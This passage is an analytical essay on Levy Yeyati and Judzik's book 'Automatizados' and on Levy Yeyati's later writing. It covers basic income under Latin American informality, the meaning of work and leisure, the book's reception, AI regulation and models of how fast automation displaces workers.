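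If a country pays every resident 10% of average income per person, the gross cost is 10% of national income. A payment of 30%, which is closer to what a person could live on, costs 30%. The net cost is lower, partly because better-off households return much of the payment in tax, but the state has to be able to levy those taxes.

Much of Latin America would struggle to do so. *Comentarios sobre "Automatizados"* puts informal work at about 50% of employment across the region and above 70% in some countries, and notes that tax bases are weak. If, for example, half of a country's income escaped the tax authorities, a payment worth 10% of national income would take 20% of the rest, on top of existing taxes. The higher rates would also give firms and workers another reason to go informal.

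Taxing AI profits seems to avoid this problem because the tax would not fall on local wages, but it works better for some countries than for others. Most of the companies that own the leading models are American or Chinese, and Argentina has no simple way to tax their profits. It could tax local firms that become more profitable by using AI, but competition may force those firms to pass their savings on to customers as lower prices. Lower prices help people who have money to spend but do little for those who have lost their income. The summary also suggests taxing natural resources, which cannot move abroad.

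Informality is also the best argument for a basic income in the region. Because a basic income does not depend on an employment contract, it would reach street vendors, delivery riders and the self-employed. The people hardest to tax are among those it would help most, which makes it both more attractive and more difficult than in a rich country.

Levy Yeyati seems less committed than Judzik to this instrument. He told El Cronista that the answer might also be more public goods or a conditional transfer. He complained that only technology billionaires such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman wanted to discuss where incomes would come from, and he thought governments had to take up the question within ten years.

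### Free time, on one condition

The office of four also shows that the book's argument about leisure depends on who receives the gain from AI. If everyone works a 40-hour week, the office uses 160 hours of labour, and after AI it needs 120. It can keep three people on 40 hours and let one go, or keep all four on 30 hours. Each hour now produces a third more, so the office could raise hourly pay by a third and leave the weekly pay of all four unchanged. But if the owners keep the gain, or customers get it through lower prices, four people on 30 hours are poorer than before unless the state makes up the difference.

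Levy Yeyati told La Voz de San Justo that his expectations about free time always assumed that society had solved "the economic problem that today we solve by working". He imagines that people would then do more of what they now do guiltily in their spare time, and even some of what they now do at work, but without pay, making it harder to tell professionals from amateurs. On page 197 of the book, he and Judzik go further, writing that in the utopia of leisure, work "is not lost, it is transformed into unpaid work".

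Unpaid work includes both playing in a band after giving up an office job and looking after a sick parent because there is no money for a carer. The musician has gained something from the end of paid work, while the person caring for a parent may have had no choice. Levy Yeyati and Judzik's condition would remove some of the compulsion by giving people an income, but it would not determine who does the chores.

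Levy Yeyati and Judzik also question the cultural importance of work. Judzik thinks people should hold less tightly to the idea that a job defines them, and mentions that the first question at a social gathering is what one does for a living. Levy Yeyati considers the duty to work a cultural norm rather than a universal one. He points to the Greek philosophers and to the aristocrats in the novels of Jane Austen and Henry James, none of whom worked in the modern sense. These examples show that people can live respected lives without a job if they have other means of support, as the aristocrats did from rents and other people's labour. Levy Yeyati does not expect everyone to take up painting, and says some people will spend their lives in front of a screen, turn to religion or start a fight club.

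In *Trabajo y sentido en la era de la inteligencia artificial* (2023), the economist Daniel Susskind, of King's College London and Oxford, reaches a similar view of the norm through a more careful argument. He reviews what philosophers and social scientists have found about work and meaning. Plato and Aristotle thought manual work and trade unfit for citizens, while many economists now say that good jobs give life its purpose. Surveys only partly support these economists. When researchers asked adults in 17 advanced economies what made their lives meaningful, 25% mentioned their occupation or career. In Britain, almost 40% of people think their job makes no meaningful contribution to the world. Susskind concludes that work can be enough to give a life meaning but is not necessary.

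The evidence on unemployment fits the book's argument less well. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose flax mill had closed. By 1932 three-quarters of its families had nobody in work. The villagers had more free time than before, yet they borrowed fewer library books, left political parties and stopped going to cultural events, and the men walked more slowly. Poverty was surely part of the reason, but later studies found that losing a job substantially reduces life satisfaction even after allowing for the lost income. A basic income would therefore not undo all the harm of losing a job.

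Susskind replies that these findings come from societies organised around work, where an unemployed person loses a place in society that everyone else still has. If most adults had no job, they might find meaning in whatever they did instead. This is a reasonable conjecture, but nobody has observed such a society.

Experiments with a guaranteed income show what people do when they have money and can still choose to work. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois an unconditional $1,000 a month for three years, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Those who got the larger payment worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Of all their uses of time, leisure increased the most. They did not find better jobs,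 and their participation in education or training did not rise significantly overall, though younger participants may have studied more.

People did use the money to free up some time, as the "option of time" implies, but most went on working much as before. There is little sign of the creative leisure Judzik hopes for, though an hour or two a week is too little time to expect much. The trial also cannot show what people would do if the payments were permanent and their neighbours had stopped working too. Participants knew the money would end after three years, which made it risky to leave a job.

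Both bodies of evidence are relevant to the choice between shorter hours for everyone and unemployment for some. The trial's participants worked a few hours less but stayed employed, while the villagers of Marienthal lost their jobs. If a society needs a quarter less labour, a 30-hour week for everyone avoids most of what made Marienthal miserable, without waiting for the slow cultural change that Levy Yeyati expects.

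## The book's reception and the authors' later views, 2024 to 2026

The authors gave several interviews about *Automatizados*, but the book received hardly any reviews. Independent criticism consists of a newspaper column about one of the book's ideas and a two-page review in an education journal, and neither writer checks the forecasts against data. Colabello read the 2018 book more closely and disputed its distinction between the stock and the flow of workers. The most useful objection to the 2024 book comes from a professor who was replying to an interview and does not mention the book.

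### The column and the review

The Buenos Aires daily La Nación ran the column in June 2024. The columnist writes about Levy Yeyati's idea that buyers will want things "made by humans", rather than about jobs and incomes, and compares AI to a nanny. A mother wants a nanny she can trust with her children, but she doesn't want them to come to prefer the nanny to her.

The columnist adds that musicians and dancers spend their lives trying to repeat a perfect performance. A machine repeats itself without effort, so perfection for a machine would mean being able to make mistakes. This might explain why audiences would tire of concerts by machines, but an engineer can easily add variation to a machine's playing. Levy Yeyati's own reason is stronger because it depends on who is performing, not on how the music sounds.

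The columnist also writes that Levy Yeyati believes AI will eventually be able to do everything, and some things better than people. That goes beyond the book, whose third hypothesis is that automation has human limits. The columnist calls on people to set limits and demand the human touch, but omits Levy Yeyati's condition that society first solve the distribution of income.

In a 2026 review, a university lecturer mostly summarizes the book's four chapters and recommends it to anyone interested in the future of work and retraining. The lecturer worries that AI may pull skilled workers down to the level of others, because their skill no longer sets them apart once an application can supply it. The lecturer also says that nobody can be certain what work people will turn to as machines take on tasks that require intelligence. This second doubt bears on the book's central argument, which depends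 on some work remaining human, but the lecturer does not pursue it.

The review also opens by misreporting a World Economic Forum forecast as 78 million new jobs and 92 million lost by 2030, which would mean a net loss of 14 million. The Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) forecasts 170 million new jobs and 92 million lost, a net gain of 78 million.

The correct figures are awkward for the book, which the lecturer could have pointed out but didn't. The World Economic Forum expects new jobs equal to 14% of present employment, which implies a starting total of about 1.2 billion jobs and a net gain of over 6%. Levy Yeyati and Judzik expect less work. They could reply that the forecast also covers the green transition, demographic change and economic shifts, so AI could be destroying more jobs than it creates while other trends make up the difference. The Forum expects more jobs for care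 workers and teachers, as Levy Yeyati and Judzik do, but also for delivery drivers and farmworkers, whose work depends much less on empathy.

### The reply in La Nación, November 2024

On 3 November 2024, La Nación published an interview with Levy Yeyati about the economic importance of AI. A professor at the Universidad de San Andrés replied a week later in the newspaper's *La inteligencia artificial descifrada* ("Artificial Intelligence Deciphered").

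The professor distinguishes machine learning from generative AI, using the first term for the analysis of large amounts of data to make predictions, as when a bank detects fraud or a factory works out which machine will break down next. Machine learning threatens routine jobs that need little analysis, while generative AI has begun to reach creative work. The professor's main point is that the newer threat adds to the older one.

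In *Opening paths to good jobs*, an interview with Brookings from about 2024, Levy Yeyati uses this contrast to show that expert opinion had reversed. He recalls that the World Bank in 2016 thought developing countries the most exposed to automation, while the International Monetary Fund (IMF) concluded the opposite in 2024. He attributes the reversal to generative AI's ability to compete in more sophisticated tasks. On the professor's reading there was no reversal, because the two institutions were studying different technologies. Generative AI has added lawyers to the workers exposed, while bank clerks remain exposed to the older technology.

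If so, the Robin Hood effect looks less certain. It narrows the gap between lawyer and clerk only if the lawyer loses more, and the professor expects the reverse. The professor thinks that substitution will start with routine jobs that require little education, and that the new jobs will demand more training than the old ones, leading to polarization. The professor's division between the technologies is too sharp, since developers build generative models by machine learning. But that hardly helps Levy Yeyati's case, because one language model can draft the lawyer's contract and process the clerk's forms.

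In the reply, the professor estimates that technology will have eliminated 240,000 jobs in Argentina by 2030 and 1,021,000 by 2035. Losses would average about 156,000 a year between 2030 and 2035. These figures are gross losses and leave out any jobs that technology creates, so they cannot show whether there will be less work in total.

The professor counts two benefits of AI to the wider economy, what firms spend on it and the productivity they gain from it. Latin America spent $11.59 billion on AI in 2023, or 0.2% of its output, and the professor estimates that machine learning added a further $58.8 billion through productivity. The productivity gain depends on firms reorganizing production and training their staff. The professor doubts that Argentina can become a leading AI power, because it had two large data centres when Brazil had nine and Chile six. None of this contradicts the book.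 Levy Yeyati had told La Voz de San Justo that AI would not make Argentina rich and could make it poorer if the country kept watching from outside.

### Regulation and foreign AI

The views that follow are Levy Yeyati's, and Judzik may not share them. Judzik has little public record on the subject since the book, apart from a four-class online course on AI and work that he and Mónica Tepfer taught at Universidad Torcuato Di Tella, starting on 30 June 2025.

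In 2025 Levy Yeyati wrote a good deal about who makes the rules for AI and who owns it. Levy Yeyati and Cortesi (2025), in *AI regulation*, gave Latin American lawmakers a 42-page guide to what other countries were doing. He drew on it for Americas Quarterly's *Regulating AI on Latin America's Terms*, which offers legislators four questions to answer before they adopt a rule:

- Is its purpose to protect rights, promote innovation or secure national interests?
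- Which AI systems carry enough risk to need closer scrutiny?
- Should it set ethical principles, technical standards or "sandboxes", where developers test a product under supervision?
- What local conditions matter, such as informal work or patchy internet access?

He hoped the region would find a "third way" between American deregulation and the European Union's stricter AI Act. He argued that clear rules attract investment, citing British financial technology and Estonia's digital government. Both countries had other attractions for investors, so these examples are weak evidence. He also described Latin America as behind on an IMF index of AI readiness. That seems inconsistent with *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025), which criticizes such indexes for rewarding patents and official strategies while overlooking informal economies and countries that put AI to use first.

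In mid-2025 he called the next 18 months, until about the end of 2026, critical. He told El Cronista in a 2025 interview that Brazil and Chile were the only Latin American countries with state policies on the questions AI raises for work and income.

Earlier in 2025, Levy Yeyati and Soledad Guilera, who directs Di Tella's programme on AI and public policy, wrote about the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in *DeepSeek Reveals Latin America's AI Crossroads*, for Americas Quarterly. They welcome the model, which cost far less to develop than its American rivals and needs less computing power, because a country without large data centres could build on it. They also warn that the region might hand its data to Chinese firms, adopt a model trained on someone else's view of the world, or lose access in a trade dispute. Running a downloaded copy on local servers would keep the data from Chinese firms and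 partly protect access, but it would not change the view of the world the model was trained on. Levy Yeyati and Guilera want governments to fund local AI firms and negotiate as a bloc. They acknowledge help from DeepSeek and ChatGPT with the article.

This matters for the book's plan to pay people out of AI's profits, because a government has a better chance of taxing those profits if some of the firms that earn them are local.

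### From how much to how fast

Levy Yeyati's views changed most on how quickly AI would affect work. In the 2024 Brookings interview, he said that firms would take longer than technologists predicted to reorganize production around AI. At the May 2025 seminar summarized by the Georgetown Americas Institute, he worried that displacement could come fast enough to overwhelm the region's weak labour institutions. He said informality might protect some occupations for a while, but displaced informal workers often have no unemployment benefits or access to retraining. He argued against waiting to see what happens and called for benefits that workers keep when they change jobs.

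In *Too Fast to Adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) turned this worry into a mathematical model. He writes that the debate has focused on how much work machines will take over, although the speed matters at least as much. He cites Project Prometheus as a sign that the pace is changing. The start-up, led by Jeff Bezos, plans to raise tens of billions of dollars for a holding company aimed at industrial firms disrupted by AI.

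The model fixes the share of workers whom machines will eventually displace and varies only the speed. Automation follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fastest in the middle and then slow again. Job losses peak at the midpoint, when the share of workers displaced each year equals the final share multiplied by the speed and divided by four. If machines eventually displace 20% of workers, then at a speed of 0.2 the transition takes about 22 years to go from 10% to 90% complete, and 1% of workers lose their jobs in the peak year. At a speed of 0.4, it takes about 11 years, and 2% lose their jobs in the peak year.

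Displaced workers then either retrain for other work or permanently stop looking for a job. More of them stop looking when workers are displaced faster than others finish retraining, and when wages in the remaining jobs are low. Faster automation therefore leaves more people permanently out of the labour force, even if the total number of jobs lost is the same. Those still working may earn more because there are fewer of them, so a rising average wage could hide the harm to those who left.

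In this account, firms automate faster than is best for society because none of them bears the burden of the longer queue that results. Levy Yeyati would expand retraining first and then let adoption accelerate, rather than simply slow AI down, because better retraining raises the speed of adoption that is best for society. Regulation, liability rules and the timing of government purchases can also affect the pace. The investor-friendly rules he recommended in 2025 would presumably speed up adoption, which makes them riskier in a country that has not yet built up its training.

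The result depends heavily on the assumption about giving up. If displaced workers gave up at a constant rate, regardless of the length of the queue or the level of wages, speed would make no difference to how many left for good. The model also assumes that nobody who leaves ever returns. Levy Yeyati supports these assumptions with research on American towns exposed to Chinese imports, where losses of jobs and pay lasted more than a decade and many people left the labour force. His other precedent, Henry Ford's introduction of the moving assembly line in 1913 and 1914, is weaker. Annual staff turnover reached 370%, and Ford more than doubled wages. Turnover that high suggests that workers were leaving jobs they disliked, which is a different problem from having no job to go to.

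The paper also departs from the book, less obviously, in assuming that displaced workers do routine tasks and retrain for non-routine ones. Levy Yeyati and Judzik had argued in 2024 that generative AI was now threatening non-routine work done by educated people. If they were right, workers would be retraining for jobs that were also at risk, and a bigger training programme would help less than the model implies. Levy Yeyati takes the final extent of automation as given in the paper, so he neither supports nor withdraws the book's forecast of less work.

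Two months later, Levy Yeyati returned to a concern from 2018, when he thought a forty-year-old was unlikely to retrain. *Too Old to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) adds age to the model. Older workers are more likely to give up and less likely to finish retraining, so an ageing workforce copes worse with the same pace of automation even if the training system is just as good.

### Fewer jobs or fewer hours

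The book called the end of work "possible and probable", but he told El Cronista that he would not say any jobs were going to disappear, and he now says he is "not apocalyptic". This is mostly a change to less dramatic wording. In the 2024 Brookings interview he had already explained "fewer jobs" as "a decline in demand for paid hours", and he told El Cronista that paid hours would fall.

His 2026 papers are gloomier than the interview. In the model, nobody works part-time. People have a job, look for one while they retrain, or leave the labour force. A lasting fall in participation is closer to the harsher version of the book's first hypothesis, in which only some people work.

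He still believes in the Robin Hood effect, and researchers at his university have since found some support for it. Cruces and colleagues (2026) report in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* that AI closed three-quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated participants. He had told Brookings that the effect was a "mixed blessing", because it would probably reduce inequality among workers while shrinking labour's share of national income. He wanted to preserve wages until society found another sustainable way to distribute income.

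His alternative for older people is a pension like New Zealand's, which pays a universal allowance instead of a sum based on past contributions. He told El Cronista that he had proposed it some 15 years earlier. The idea suits a future with fewer paid hours, since people who work less also contribute less. He admitted that most Argentines are attached to the contributory system and that many would protest if everyone received the same amount.

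### Prediction and alignment

In a July newspaper column, *La profecía que se devora a sí misma* ("The Prophecy That Devours Itself"), Levy Yeyati (2026) argues against people who promise that AI's computing power will make the future perfectly predictable. He writes that they overlook how freedom depends on uncertainty. He begins with *Devs*, Alex Garland's television series about engineers whose quantum computer can simulate any moment of the past or future. The column is consistent with the book, in which he and Judzik see some reason for optimism because people can act. It also suggests reading their forecast of less work as a warning that people can still act on.

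In October 2026 La Nación published an interview with Levy Yeyati, mainly about Argentina and his new novel set in the crisis of 2001. The introduction reported that he sees alignment, or getting AI to pursue what people intend, as the key issue in AI. The book's four questions would all remain even if alignment were solved, because an employer could still use a perfectly obedient machine to replace a worker.
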